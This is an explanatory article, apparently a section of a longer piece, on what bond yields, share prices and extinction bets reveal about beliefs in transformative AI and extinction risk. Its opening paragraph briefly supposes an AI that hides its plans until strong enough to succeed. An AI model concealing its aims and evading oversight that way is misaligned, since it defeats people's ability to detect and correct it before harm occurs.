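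Yudkowsky, who is usually much more pessimistic than Hanson, wrote that if governments enforced this worldwide, "I could see it actually helping." The proposal gives developers a reason for caution that ordinary insurance does not. But legislators would have to choose M and F, so the premium would partly reflect their view of how close a near miss came to extinction. The proposal also depends on near misses happening before extinction, and an AI that hid its plans until it was strong enough to succeed might never cause an accident that anyone could sue over.

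### Prepaid bets

In the remaining design, the optimist pays the pessimist up front. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who finds fears of AI extinction fanciful, sent Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" then. The terms also specify which kinds of AI apocalypse count, but this does not affect the payment. Caplan said he would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he would have no way to collect afterward.

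If the world survives, this is a thirteen-year loan at a real interest rate of about 5.5%. Whether it is a good deal for Yudkowsky depends on what else money can earn. At a real rate of 2%, someone who will owe $200 in thirteen years has to set aside 200 / 1.02^13 = $154.61 today. Paying that for $100 makes sense only if there is a good enough chance of never having to repay. If p is the probability of extinction before 2030, the borrower gains when

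(1 − p) × 154.61 < 100

which means that p must be above about 35%. At a real rate of 3%, the threshold falls to 27%. At 5.5%, it falls to zero, because the bet then costs no more than any other loan. Caplan regarded it as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

At a 2% interest rate, Caplan, the lender, comes out ahead if the chance of repayment is better than 65%, whether the risk is extinction or default. One reader thought the biggest uncertainty was whether both men would remember and bother to settle the bet. Another suspected that Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower was connected to his views on AI. Someone who expects to be dead by 2030 has little reason to save for a debt due that year, so a careful lender will charge more, and the extra interest will look just like fear of extinction.

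Collateral would protect the lender, but it can defeat the purpose of the bet, which is to give the borrower more money to spend before extinction. If Yudkowsky had to lock up $154.61 in bonds to receive $100, he would have less to spend than if he had never made the bet. A house works better as security because the borrower can keep living in it.

The bet does not show that Yudkowsky put the chance of extinction above 35%. The stake was only $100, and he said in the comments that the bet did not necessarily reflect a firm view. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted Caplan's winning streak on the side of human survival.

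In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan described a second bet, in which he paid Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, also due by January 1, 2030. With less than four years to run, the real interest rate is at least 19%. If money could earn 2% elsewhere, the borrower would have to put the chance of extinction above about 46% for the bet to be worthwhile. Caplan wrote that he had never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the time left. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 40% still sees a 60% chance of having to repay everything.

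People with more extreme beliefs do act on them. The radio preacher Harold Camping announced that the world as people knew it would end on May 21, 2011. In the two weeks before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered his followers a choice between $5 at once and a larger sum four weeks later (*The Economics of Faith*, 2012). Each person marked the smallest later payment they would accept, up to $500. The researchers tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count, and if it did, they drew the later amount at random. Of the 23 followers, 22 had a cutoff at the $500 maximum, and the other chose $200. Among 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a judgment day but don't claim to know the date, the median cutoff was $7.

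Augenblick and colleagues calculated that a typical follower must have been at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy. The experiment avoided the problem of default because the researchers, not the believers, had to pay later. But it could detect only very strong beliefs, because people also want more money simply for waiting. The Adventists, who had no prophecy to worry about, wanted 40% more to wait a month. A 0.1% chance that the world would end in that month should have raised the $7 they asked for by less than a cent.

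The economist Scott Sumner commented under Caplan's 2017 post that, apart from its value as public debate, the bet was just a loan, and wondered whether a mortgage would still be due after the end of the world. Extinction cancels debts to banks just as it cancels debts to Caplan, so a believer who can get a bank loan at a real rate below 5.5% should prefer it, whatever the chance of extinction. People with savings don't need a lender, because they can spend some of the money they would have put into bonds. Borrowing is the only one of these designs that lets people benefit from a correct belief in extinction while they are still alive, and it already has an enormous market in which the interest rate is the price.

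## Why expected advanced AI should raise real interest rates

The interest rate on a prepaid bet depends on two people, while the real rate on government bonds depends on everyone who saves or borrows. If enough of them expected AI to kill them or make them rich, the rate should rise for all of them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in January 2023. They used interest rates partly because they could find nothing better. Halperin said in *Basil Halperin*, an episode of the Justified Posteriors podcast, that he periodically searches for a real-money market on when advanced AI will arrive, or on economic growth far into the future, and finds almost nothing. The best he knew of was a Kalshi market on whether AI would, by 2030, pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

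The argument starts with why people save, which is to move consumption from today to a later date. People who expect to be far richer next year have little reason to save, because they would be taking money from their poorer selves and giving it to their richer ones. Economists call this preference for steady consumption over time consumption smoothing. People who expect everyone to be dead next year have no reason to save at all. In both cases people want to lend less and borrow more, so the interest rate has to rise until lending and borrowing match again. In the Macro Musings interview, Halperin compared this to the price of apples, which goes up when there are fewer of them.

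If investors expect growth, companies also push interest rates up by borrowing to build data centers. Halperin mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion and thought such borrowing was probably already raising rates a little.

### The Ramsey rule

The rule comes from the same choice that determines M. Someone who lends one unit of consumption for a year at a real rate r gives up u′(C₀) of satisfaction today. Next year they get back 1 + r units, each worth u′(C₁), discounted by β for impatience. They keep lending until the two sides are equal:

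u′(C₀) = β × (1 + r) × u′(C₁)

To get an interest rate out of this, one has to know how quickly an extra unit loses its value as people get richer. The usual assumption is that u′(C) = C^(−1/σ). If consumption grows at a rate g, the equation becomes

1 + r = (1/β) × (1 + g)^(1/σ)

Taking logarithms of both sides, and using the fact that the logarithm of 1 + r is close to r when r is small, gives the Ramsey rule:

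r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. ρ now stands for impatience, the yearly rate at which people discount the future just because it comes later.

The remaining symbol, σ, is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift consumption between dates when the interest rate changes. If σ is 0.5, a rise of one percentage point in r makes people postpone enough spending for their consumption to grow half a point faster. People with a low σ strongly dislike uneven consumption. When they expect to be rich later they are very keen to borrow now, and it takes a very high interest rate to stop them. (The January 2023 post uses σ for the inverse of this number, so its version of the rule is r = ρ + σg.)

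With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, not far from current rates in rich countries. Growth of 30% gives 31%, close to the exact answer of 31.3%. Real rates in the data that Chow and colleagues collected never went above 5%.

The 31% figure depends heavily on σ, which economists usually set between 0.2 and 2. With 30% growth, the real rate would be 16% if σ is 2 and 151% if σ is 0.2. But even 16% is more than three times the highest rate in the data.

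Extinction risk works like extra impatience. If x is the chance each year that humanity dies out, then

r = ρ + x + g/σ

This simple sum is too low for very large risks. Chow and colleagues give the example of a 50% chance of extinction next year. Someone who borrows $10 at zero interest then expects to repay only $5 on average, and would want to keep borrowing until the rate reached 100%.

These figures assume that consumption stays on the same path when beliefs change. In practice, people would probably spend more immediately. Consumption would then grow more slowly from its higher level, so g would fall and offset part of the rise in r. Over the years, though, lower saving would leave fewer machines and buildings, which would raise the return on each and push r up again. Long-term rates should therefore respond more fully than short-term ones.

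Chow and colleagues (2023) also check whether the rule depends on treating the whole economy as one immortal household, and it mostly doesn't. When people can't insure themselves against losing their income, they save more as a precaution, which lowers the real rate. But in the standard version of that model, an extra point of growth still raises the real rate by 1/σ points. The link also holds when each generation saves only for its own old age. It fails in some other models, such as the one in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

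### Uncertain growth

The Ramsey rule treats growth as if everyone knew it in advance. The more general Euler equation drops that assumption:

1 = β × s × E[u′(C₁) / u′(C₀)] × (1 + r)

Here s is the probability that humanity survives the year, and E is the average over the futures in which it survives. (The 2023 paper calls s the probability of death, but the equation makes sense only if s is the probability of survival.) If s falls, r has to rise to keep the right-hand side equal to 1.

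The equation averages the value of an extra unit of consumption, not growth itself. Suppose consumption will either stay flat next year or grow by 30%, with equal probability. Average growth is 15%, and if that were certain, the real rate would also be 15%, ignoring impatience and with σ at 1. Under uncertainty, the flat outcome counts for more because an extra unit is worth more when people are poorer. It is worth 1 if consumption stays flat and 1/1.3 = 0.77 if it grows, which averages 0.885 and gives a real rate of 13%.

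If the logarithm of growth follows a bell curve with mean g and variance Var, the equation simplifies to

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

with the extinction risk now included in ρ. For ordinary booms and recessions the last term hardly matters. A standard deviation of 2% is a variance of 0.0004, which lowers the real rate by 0.02 points when σ is 1.

The variance term matters much more when people are unsure about the long-run growth rate itself, because an error in that rate compounds every year. In Andrews and Farboodi's version, the term grows in proportion to the length of the loan, so a standard deviation of 2% in the long-run growth rate lowers a thirty-year yield by 0.6 percentage points. News that AI might either greatly help or greatly harm the economy could therefore lower yields even if it raised expected growth. Andrews and Farboodi also find this possibility in the June 2026 version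 of the paper by Chow and colleagues.

But beliefs about AI don't look much like a bell curve. Suppose people think consumption is equally likely to stay flat for thirty years or to grow by 30% a year. Average growth is again 15%. But in the boom people end up more than 2,600 times richer, so a bond payment is worth almost nothing to them, and the bond's price is about half of what it would be if consumption were certain to stay flat. Halving the price of a thirty-year bond adds only 2.3 percentage points to its annual yield. A 50% chance of the boom therefore raises yields much less than the Ramsey rule's 31% would suggest.

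### From probabilities to yields

The same arithmetic gives a general formula. Let P be the probability that M, the weight investors put on a payment, is about zero when a bond pays out T years from now. Extinction takes M to zero at once, while explosive growth does so gradually. With σ at 1, ten years of 30% growth instead of 2% leave M at 9% of what it would otherwise have been, and twenty years leave it below 1%. How quickly AI arrives doesn't matter, as long as people are very rich by the time the bond pays.

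If M is unaffected in all other futures, the bond's price falls to 1 − P times its old price. With interest compounding continuously, the yield is −ln(price)/T for each dollar that the bond will pay, so it rises by

−ln(1 − P) / T

The thirty-year bond that yields 2% costs $55.21 per $100. A 20% chance of extinction or explosive growth lowers its price to $44.17. The formula gives a 0.74-point rise in the yield. With the yearly compounding that the $55.21 price assumes, the rise is almost the same, at 0.76 points, which takes the yield to 2.76%.

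The table gives the rise in yield, in percentage points, for several probabilities and maturities.

| Chance of extinction or explosive growth before the bond pays | 10-year bond | 20-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23.0 | 11.5 | 7.7 |

Credit analysts use nearly the same formula to work out how likely a government is to default from the cost of insuring its bonds. Chow and colleagues did this to remove default risk from their interest rate data, assuming that lenders recover 60% of their money after a default. If lenders recover nothing, the default formula becomes the one above.

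The effect on a long bond also depends on what investors expect after the first few years. A 50% chance within ten years adds 6.9 points to a ten-year yield. If investors think the chance falls to zero after year ten, it adds only 2.3 points to a thirty-year yield. If they think the same yearly odds will continue, the total chance over thirty years is 87.5% and the thirty-year yield also rises by 6.9 points.

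In the January 2023 post, Chow and colleagues put their own assumptions into a fuller model:

- The economy grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives.
- The chance of its arrival is 2% a year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052, roughly following a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra.
- When it arrives, there is a 15% chance that humanity dies out and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year.
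- ρ is 1% and σ is 1.

With no chance of transformative AI, the model's thirty-year real rate is 2.8%. With Cotra's forecast, it is 5.9%, or 3.1 percentage points higher. Her yearly odds imply a chance of about 63% by 2052, for which the short formula gives a similar increase of 3.3 points.

Chow and colleagues then vary the odds. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027, with the same yearly chance afterward, adds 13 percentage points to the real interest rate, and a 50% chance by 2032 adds 6.5. A 20% chance by 2043 adds 1.1 points, and a 10% chance adds 0.5. They also add a 20% chance that growth stops by 2053, which gives people a reason to save, and Cotra's forecast still raises the rate by 2.1 points.

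### What a moderate yield rules out

To turn a yield into a probability, we need to know what the yield would be if nobody expected transformative AI. The model is little help with this, because it predicts a yield of 2.8%, while the actual thirty-year real rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues replied that simple models are known to predict rates that are too high, and that the change in the rate is more informative than its level. That is a sensible way to use the model, but the 1.2-point error is about as large as the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, so a chance of that size could easily go unnoticed.

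The thirty-year real rate was 2.75% in March 2026, but what it implies about investors' expectations depends on what the rate would have been without AI. If it would have been 2%, the formula implies that investors saw about a 20% chance of extinction or explosive growth within thirty years. If it would have been 1.5%, the implied chance is 31%, and if it would have been 2.75%, the implied chance is zero. All three rates without AI are plausible, since the models that Christensen and Rudebusch ran give estimates of long-run real rates that differ by about a percentage point.

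A confident forecast of early arrival would be much easier to see in interest rates. Suppose investors saw a 50% chance of advanced AI arriving within ten years, and the same yearly odds after that. If the thirty-year real rate were 2.75%, the rate without AI would have to be about −4.2%, which is far below anyone's estimate.

Chow and colleagues also concluded in January 2023 that investors were decisively rejecting transformative AI within ten years. That conclusion is much safer than the one about the next thirty to fifty years. Investors could not have been confident that transformative AI would arrive within ten years, but they could have thought there was a 10% or 20% chance of it within thirty. In the Macro Musings interview, Halperin made the narrower claim that interest rates rule out a confident expectation of explosive growth soon, and said he still considered such growth quite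 possible in the long run.

### Growth and extinction in the same yield

Andrews and Farboodi set M to zero both after extinction and in an economy of unlimited plenty, so the two have the same effect on bond prices in their model. A high yield therefore would not show which one investors expected.

In the January 2023 model, the prospect of extinction raises real rates slightly more than the prospect of safe transformative AI, because extinction is immediate, whereas growth takes some years to make people rich. The thirty-year real rate is 5.8% if transformative AI is certain to be safe and 6.3% if it is certain to kill everyone. Reducing the chance of extinction from the baseline of 15% to zero would lower the rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which is less than bond yields often move in a week.

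So even if investors took AI very seriously, a discovery that made it completely safe would barely change bond yields. A large fall in yields would be just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that investors feared AI less, no longer expected rapid growth, or thought that both the danger and the growth would come later.

Smaller changes are ambiguous in the same way. With σ at 1, a 2% yearly risk of extinction and an extra two points of yearly growth would each raise the real rate by two points. Telling them apart requires other evidence that responds differently to growth and to extinction. Share prices seem the obvious candidate, since they should rise with profits and fall with the risk of extinction.

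### Share prices

The trouble with shares is that growth raises interest rates as well as profits, and which effect wins depends on σ. Consider shares in the whole economy, whose dividends D grow at the same rate g as consumption. Leaving aside the extra return that investors want for taking risk, their price is

price = D / (r − g)

Substituting the Ramsey rule for r gives

price = D / (ρ + x + g × (1/σ − 1))

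If σ is 1, g drops out because the higher interest rate cancels the higher dividends. If σ is below 1, the interest rate rises by more than growth does and the price falls. If σ is above 1, the price rises.

Higher expected growth can raise or lower share prices, depending on σ. Suppose ρ is 3%, there is no extinction risk, and expected growth doubles from 2% to 4%. If σ is 0.5, share prices fall by more than a quarter, from 20 times dividends to about 14. If σ is 2, they double, from 50 times dividends to 100.

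Economists don't agree on which case is closer to the truth. Macroeconomists often set σ below 1, while researchers who study asset prices typically set it above 1. Chow and colleagues cite one estimate as low as 0.1, based on how borrowers choose the size of their mortgages when the interest rate jumps at certain thresholds. At that value, each extra point of growth would add ten points to the real rate, and shares would fall sharply. (One sentence in the 2023 paper has the rule backwards and says that growth lowers share prices when σ is above 1, but its own example with σ at 0.1 has them falling.)

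Extinction risk lowers share prices whatever σ is, so it can cancel out the effect of faster expected growth. Suppose σ is 2 and shares cost 50 times dividends. If expected growth rises from 2% to 4% and the yearly risk of extinction rises from zero to 1%, shares still cost 50 times dividends. Someone who watched only the stock market would conclude that nothing had changed, but the real interest rate would have risen from 4% to 6%.

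In this simple model, someone who knew σ could use the two prices together to estimate extinction risk. A real rate of 6% and shares at 50 times dividends, which is a dividend yield of 2%, imply growth of 4%. Under the Ramsey rule, impatience accounts for 3 points of the 6% and growth for 2, which leaves 1% for extinction risk. If σ were 4 instead of 2, growth would account for only 1 point and the extinction risk would be 2%. An error in σ therefore changes this estimate a great deal. Actual share prices also include a reward for risk that varies over time.

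A company's share price relative to the rest of the market mainly reflects how much investors expect that company to earn. In a September 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin noted that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, had risen by roughly 1,000% since the January 2023 post, while the thirty-year real rate had risen by about one percentage point. Both changes are consistent with investors expecting enormous sales of AI chips in an economy growing at 2% or 3% a year.

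## Models in which advanced AI leaves interest rates unchanged or lowers them

Growth raises interest rates as the Ramsey rule predicts only if savers behave in certain ways. At a minimum, someone has to foresee explosive growth or extinction for either to affect yields today, although Chow and colleagues point out that households can be entirely short-sighted as long as financial markets are not. The rule's other assumptions are easier to doubt, and economists have built models that drop one or another of them. In several of these models, growth raises rates much less than the rule predicts, or even lowers them. The effect of extinction risk on rates is harder to eliminate by changing the assumptions.

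### New goods and better goods

The rule assumes that an extra dollar matters less to people once they are rich. The economist Philip Trammell showed in 2023 that the assumption can fail if growth keeps bringing new things to buy.

Suppose someone spends $100 a year on each of 500 products. If their income doubles and the products stay the same, they spend $200 on each, and with σ at 1 the last dollar is worth half as much to them as before. But if the number of products doubles too, they still spend $100 on each, and the last dollar is worth as much as before. The prospect of this growth gives them no reason to save less, so it does not change the interest rate.

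New products can keep interest rates from rising only if they arrive almost as fast as incomes grow. If incomes grow by 30% a year and the number of products by 20%, spending on each product grows by about 8%, which adds about 8 percentage points to the real rate. AI that mostly made existing products cheaper would raise rates even more.

Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* in January 2025, argued that improvements in quality could also lower interest rates. Televisions, for example, have become better as well as cheaper. If goods improve greatly while their prices stay the same, he argued, a dollar will buy more satisfaction in the future than it does now, so people should save more.

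That is only half of the effect. Better goods make each dollar go further, but they also leave people more satisfied already, so that a further improvement matters less. If quality improves at a yearly rate g while spending stays flat, the two effects combine to give

r = ρ + g × (1/σ − 1)

With ρ at 1% and quality improving by 10% a year, the real rate is 11% if σ is 0.5, 1% if σ is 1, and −4% if σ is 2. So Decker's conclusion holds only if σ is above 1. It also requires the price index used for inflation-linked bonds to leave out the improvement. If statisticians record a better television as a cheaper one, the improvement counts as ordinary growth and the Ramsey rule applies in full.

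Neither argument affects the extinction channel, because new products have no value to people who don't survive to buy them. So if new goods did cancel the effect of growth on interest rates, a low real rate would still be evidence that investors don't expect extinction soon, but it wouldn't show whether they expect a boom.

### Standing relative to others

People may also care more about how their consumption compares with other people's than about how much they consume. Chow and colleagues consider an extreme case in which satisfaction depends only on the difference between a person's consumption and the average. If AI makes everyone ten times richer, consuming an extra $1,000 still raises a person's position relative to the average by $1,000. Growth then gives nobody a reason to save less, and only the risk of extinction raises rates.

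This result depends on people comparing themselves in dollars. If they compare in percentages instead, a $1,000 lead shrinks from 2% when average consumption is $50,000 to 0.2% when it is $500,000. Extra money then buys less standing in a richer world, which makes saving less attractive. If people care only about the ratio of their consumption to the average, the real rate is ρ + g, the same as under the Ramsey rule with σ = 1, so 30% growth still adds 30 percentage points.

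Chow and colleagues report that the real rate still rises with growth in the milder case where people get used to their own past standard of living. Concern for status therefore undermines the growth channel only in a rather special form, and much less convincingly than new goods do.

### Uncertain growth and precautionary saving

People also save in case they become poorer, and the variance term in the Ramsey rule reflects this precautionary saving. In the standard model, uncertainty about the size of the gains from AI can shrink the rise in rates but can't reverse it. If AI makes people richer in some futures and poorer in none, the average of M falls and the real rate rises. The rate can fall only if savers see some chance that AI will leave them worse off.

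Even a modest chance that people become poorer may be enough to lower interest rates. Suppose that in ten years people will be ten times richer with a probability of 80%, and half as rich as today with a probability of 20%. On average, they will be about eight times richer. Suppose also that a unit of consumption is worth eight times as much to them when their consumption halves (σ = 1/3). A unit is worth almost nothing by comparison if they become ten times richer, so the price of a ten-year bond that pays one unit is about 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and its yield is −4.6%. The yield would be zero with no impatience and no change in consumption. If σ is 1, the same beliefs give a yield of +7.6%.

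Extinction risk still raises the yield. A 10% chance that nobody survives the decade lowers the bond's price to 1.44 and raises its yield to −3.6%, if the other odds stay the same given survival.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, show how strong the effect of uncertainty can be even when AI only ever makes people richer. They start from investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $155 billion in 2022 and is forecast to total about $755 billion in 2026. In their model, spending on the scale expected by 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector jumps by a factor of about 2.7. They infer from share prices that the chance of another such jump after 2030 is about 4% a year. Long-run growth then averages about 7% a year, but much of it comes in rare jumps.

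To see how this affects interest rates, they add the leaps to a standard model that also contains occasional disasters. In the version where AI has come to dominate the economy, each leap nearly doubles consumption. A 4% yearly chance of a leap adds about 3.7 percentage points to average growth. If the extra growth were certain, it would raise the real rate by the same amount, since σ is 1 in the model. The table shows what happens when it is uncertain. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike uncertain consumption, and the equity premium is the extra return investors expect on shares over safe bonds.

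| Risk aversion | Safe rate without AI leaps | Safe rate with them | Equity premium without AI leaps | Equity premium with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90% | 5.85% | 0.12% | 1.84% |
| 3 | 3.63% | 4.16% | 0.39% | 3.53% |
| 6 | 3.10% | 3.18% | 0.92% | 4.51% |

At a risk aversion of 3, about six-sevenths of the effect on the safe rate disappears. The remaining half a percentage point would be very hard to detect in bond yields. Wachter and Wachter think the figures understate the full effect, because consumption would keep catching up for years after each leap. But if the figures are even roughly right, investors could expect growth of 7% a year with little visible effect on bond yields.

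### Workers who hold bonds and owners who hold shares

In the models so far, everyone has the same prospects. But AI could make some people much richer while taking away other people's wages, in which case the effect on interest rates depends on who buys bonds.

New York University economist Caleb Maresca models the effect of AI that can do most human work in the 2026 paper *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. According to the abstract, growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% a year, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if the economy adopts AI very quickly.

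Some households in the model live on their wages and can't buy risky assets. When AI threatens their wages, they save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", according to Maresca, quoted in Blockworks' July 2026 newsletter *AI could send interest rates higher*. They can only put the money in bonds, so bond prices rise and yields fall. Shareholders expect to gain from the same automation and have little wish to hold bonds.

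A small example shows how this can happen in a booming economy. Suppose workers and owners each consume 50 this year. Next year workers will consume 49 and owners 62, so total consumption grows by 11%. If ρ is 2% and σ is 1, the Ramsey rule gives a rate of zero for workers, whose consumption is shrinking by 2%, and 26% for owners, whose consumption is growing by 24%.

Because the two groups would accept such different interest rates, workers should be lending to owners. Owners would gladly borrow at 5% or 10%, and workers would gladly lend at those rates. Without obstacles, owners would keep borrowing until the rate was far above zero, so the model needs a reason why they don't borrow enough to push it up. The equity premium suggests two possible reasons. Someone who borrows at zero to buy shares earns over 20% a year on average, and would turn that down only if shares were extremely risky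 or lenders refused to lend more.

This is probably the most doubtful part of the argument. The owners of AI can compete for workers' savings, for example when technology companies borrow to build data centers. But many households keep their small savings in the bank because they can't afford to lose them. Andrews and Farboodi treat this kind of model as a serious alternative to the usual reading of bond yields. In such a model the growth channel fails, because we can no longer infer what bond buyers expect for themselves from the growth of the whole economy.

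Extinction risk would still raise interest rates, because workers have good reason to save for unemployment but not for a future they don't expect to live to see. In the example, a 2% yearly risk of extinction would raise the workers' rate from zero to about 2%.

### AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) explores the idea that workers might buy shares in AI companies, if they could, as insurance against losing their jobs to AI. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, specified the model and had AI agents write most of the paper.

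The "singularity" in the title is a sudden leap in AI. When it comes, total consumption rises by half, but the typical household's share of it falls by half, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends grow by 20%. AI shares therefore pay most when the household is short of money. They are only partial insurance, because many of the gains go to founders and early investors whose stakes the household can't buy, or to companies that don't exist yet.

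With a 1% yearly chance of such a leap and no risk of extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends and other shares cost 13.3 times. If one leap in five causes extinction, these ratios fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because insurance is useless if nobody survives to collect it. A high price for AI shares may therefore partly reflect people's fear of what AI will do to them, not only optimism.

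Under the same assumptions, a 1% yearly chance of a leap that leaves the household 25% poorer lowers the interest rate on safe bonds by about two percentage points, even though the leap makes the economy as a whole much richer. The rate falls because a unit of consumption is worth about three times as much to the household after such a leap. If one leap in five means extinction, the rate falls by about 1.5 points. The possibility of extinction pushes the rate up, but the household's fear of poverty outweighs this effect unless more than about two-thirds of leaps mean extinction.

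### Rich households that keep saving

Interest rates could also fall if the owners who gain from AI save much of their gains. Rich people save a great deal in practice, even though the Ramsey rule implies that owners who expect to be richer want to spend more now. Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (2022) describes research by Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi, who found that the top 10% of American earners save a much larger share of their income than everyone else.

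Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, applies this to AI. Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, assumes that the owners of capital enjoy wealth for its own sake, as well as what it buys. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate is

R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they enjoy having it. If θ is zero, the rate is just ρ, however rich they are. If θ is above zero, they are content with a lower return as they get richer. AI shifts income from workers to owners, who save more of it, so the rate falls.

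In Caballero's model, the economy can settle with either little AI capital or a lot, and the interest rate is lower with a lot. Caballero's illustrative numbers imply a small fall, from about 3.0% to 2.6%, whereas the rate in Maresca's model is near zero.

An economy that starts with little AI capital would never reach the richer state if investors had accurate expectations, because they wouldn't build enough. In Caballero's model, it gets there only through a period of excessive optimism, which raises interest rates along the way. Investors overestimate what capital will earn, so share prices rise and companies build. The interest rate then equals the true return on capital plus the extra return investors wrongly expect. If capital really earns 2% and investors expect another 3 points, the rate is 5%. The optimism fades as the extra returns fail to appear. If companies have built enough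 data centers by then, share prices fall but the economy stays rich. Otherwise, the economy returns to where it began.

The growth channel therefore raises interest rates during the boom and lowers them afterward. An investor who foresaw this would expect high short-term rates for some years and lower ones later, so a thirty-year yield might hardly change. Forward rates for different decades would reveal more. The interest rate in the model is the return investors think they earn on capital, and there is no separate safe bond, so the model can't be used to estimate how much of the effect would reach government debt.

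Caballero leaves out extinction, but a yearly extinction risk x can easily be added as extra impatience, which changes the formula to (ρ + x) / (1 + θW). In the rich state, a 2% risk raises the rate by about 0.7 percentage points if wealth stays the same. The effect is weaker than under the Ramsey rule because owners who enjoy being wealthy keep more of their savings even when they may not live to spend them.

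### The race for wealth before AI arrives

Saving for reasons other than future consumption can also raise interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that transformative AI will replace all human workers and that each household's share of the AI workers will depend on how much capital it owns. Productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year when the AI arrives. Households don't know when that will be, but they all assign the same probabilities to the possible dates, which Maresca based on forecasts by Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus.

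The parameter λ sets how strongly a household's share of AI labor depends on its wealth. At λ = 0, every household gets the same share, so nobody has an extra reason to accumulate capital, and the one-year interest rate is about 3%. At λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labor, and the one-year rate rises to between 10% and 16%. Higher values of λ raise the rate further, but by progressively smaller amounts.

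The rush to save raises interest rates because households want capital, and bonds don't count toward their share of AI labor. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI arrives next year, and that each $100 of capital would then bring its owner AI labor worth another $200. If we ignore how much richer everyone would be by then, capital carries an expected bonus of $10 per $100, so a bond has to pay about ten percentage points more than the ordinary return on capital before anyone will hold it. The extra saving also produces more buildings and machines, which lowers the ordinary return on capital. Maresca compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma because every household gives up consumption to get ahead of the others, but none gets ahead.

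The result depends on assuming that bonds, unlike capital, earn no share of AI labor. If they did, lenders wouldn't need the ten points of compensation, and the extra saving would tend to lower rates. One argument for Maresca's assumption is that someone who holds bonds when AI arrives may no longer be able to afford shares in AI companies.

This race strengthens the growth channel, at least for the years before AI arrives. The model leaves out extinction risk, which would raise rates in the usual way but also make the race less worthwhile, because the winners might not live to use their AI workers.

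The two models by Maresca give opposite answers largely because they differ in which assets households can buy. In the 2025 model every household can buy capital, so they all avoid bonds, while in the 2026 model wage earners cannot buy risky assets, so they crowd into bonds. Blockworks reports that Maresca told readers of the later paper that the two "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". That range runs from near zero to 16%, which makes it hard to infer beliefs about AI from a yield of 2.75%. Most people in rich countries probably fall between the two cases, with a few shares in a pension fund and most of their income from work.

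### Whether explosive growth would swamp these effects

Defenders of the interest-rate argument can reply that growth of 30% a year would outweigh most of these complications. Chow and colleagues argue something similar about status, saying that rapid growth still raises the real rate unless people care only about their relative position. The reply works well for status and reasonably well for new goods, which would have to arrive extremely fast to offset such growth.

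It works less well against precautionary saving. In the example with an 80% chance of a boom, making people a thousand times richer instead of ten times richer leaves the bond's yield at −4.6%, because a payment in the boom was already worth almost nothing and a larger boom can barely reduce its value. The yield depends on the chance of becoming poor, and turns positive once that chance is below 12.5%, however large the boom is.

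In Maresca's 2026 model, growth is 11%, nine points above the usual 2%. Under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, those nine points would add nine points to the interest rate, but in the model the rate falls. Faster growth does not raise the interest rate if all the gains go to people who do not set bond prices.

But the faster the economy grows, the harder it is to keep everyone else from benefiting. Suppose workers start with half of all consumption and AI leaves their consumption unchanged. Their share of the total falls to 18% after ten years of 11% growth, or to under 4% after ten years of 30% growth. If by then the government gives them an extra 5% of total consumption, their consumption rises over the decade by about 2.5% a year with 11% growth and about 9% a year with 30% growth. At σ = 1, the 9% rise adds about nine points to the interest rate at which they are willing to lend.

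Chen reaches a similar conclusion about taxes. In one case total consumption rises tenfold, but the household keeps only a twentieth of its former share, so its consumption halves. With a 30% tax on the owners of AI, the household consumes 3.5 times what it did before the leap, even though more than a quarter of the revenue is wasted.

So the reply is fairly strong unless people expect no sharing at all. Bond buyers who think AI will make the economy fourteen times larger in a decade may still accept a yield near zero if they doubt that any of the gains will reach them.

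## Whether growth and fear of death have moved interest rates before

These models predict different responses from bond buyers who expect a boom, and there is some historical evidence of how buyers behave. The evidence includes decades of yields and growth forecasts from many countries, and studies of how much people save when they expect shorter lives. But when Chow and colleagues searched in 2023 for research on existential risk and real interest rates, they found essentially none.

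### Growth forecasts and real yields

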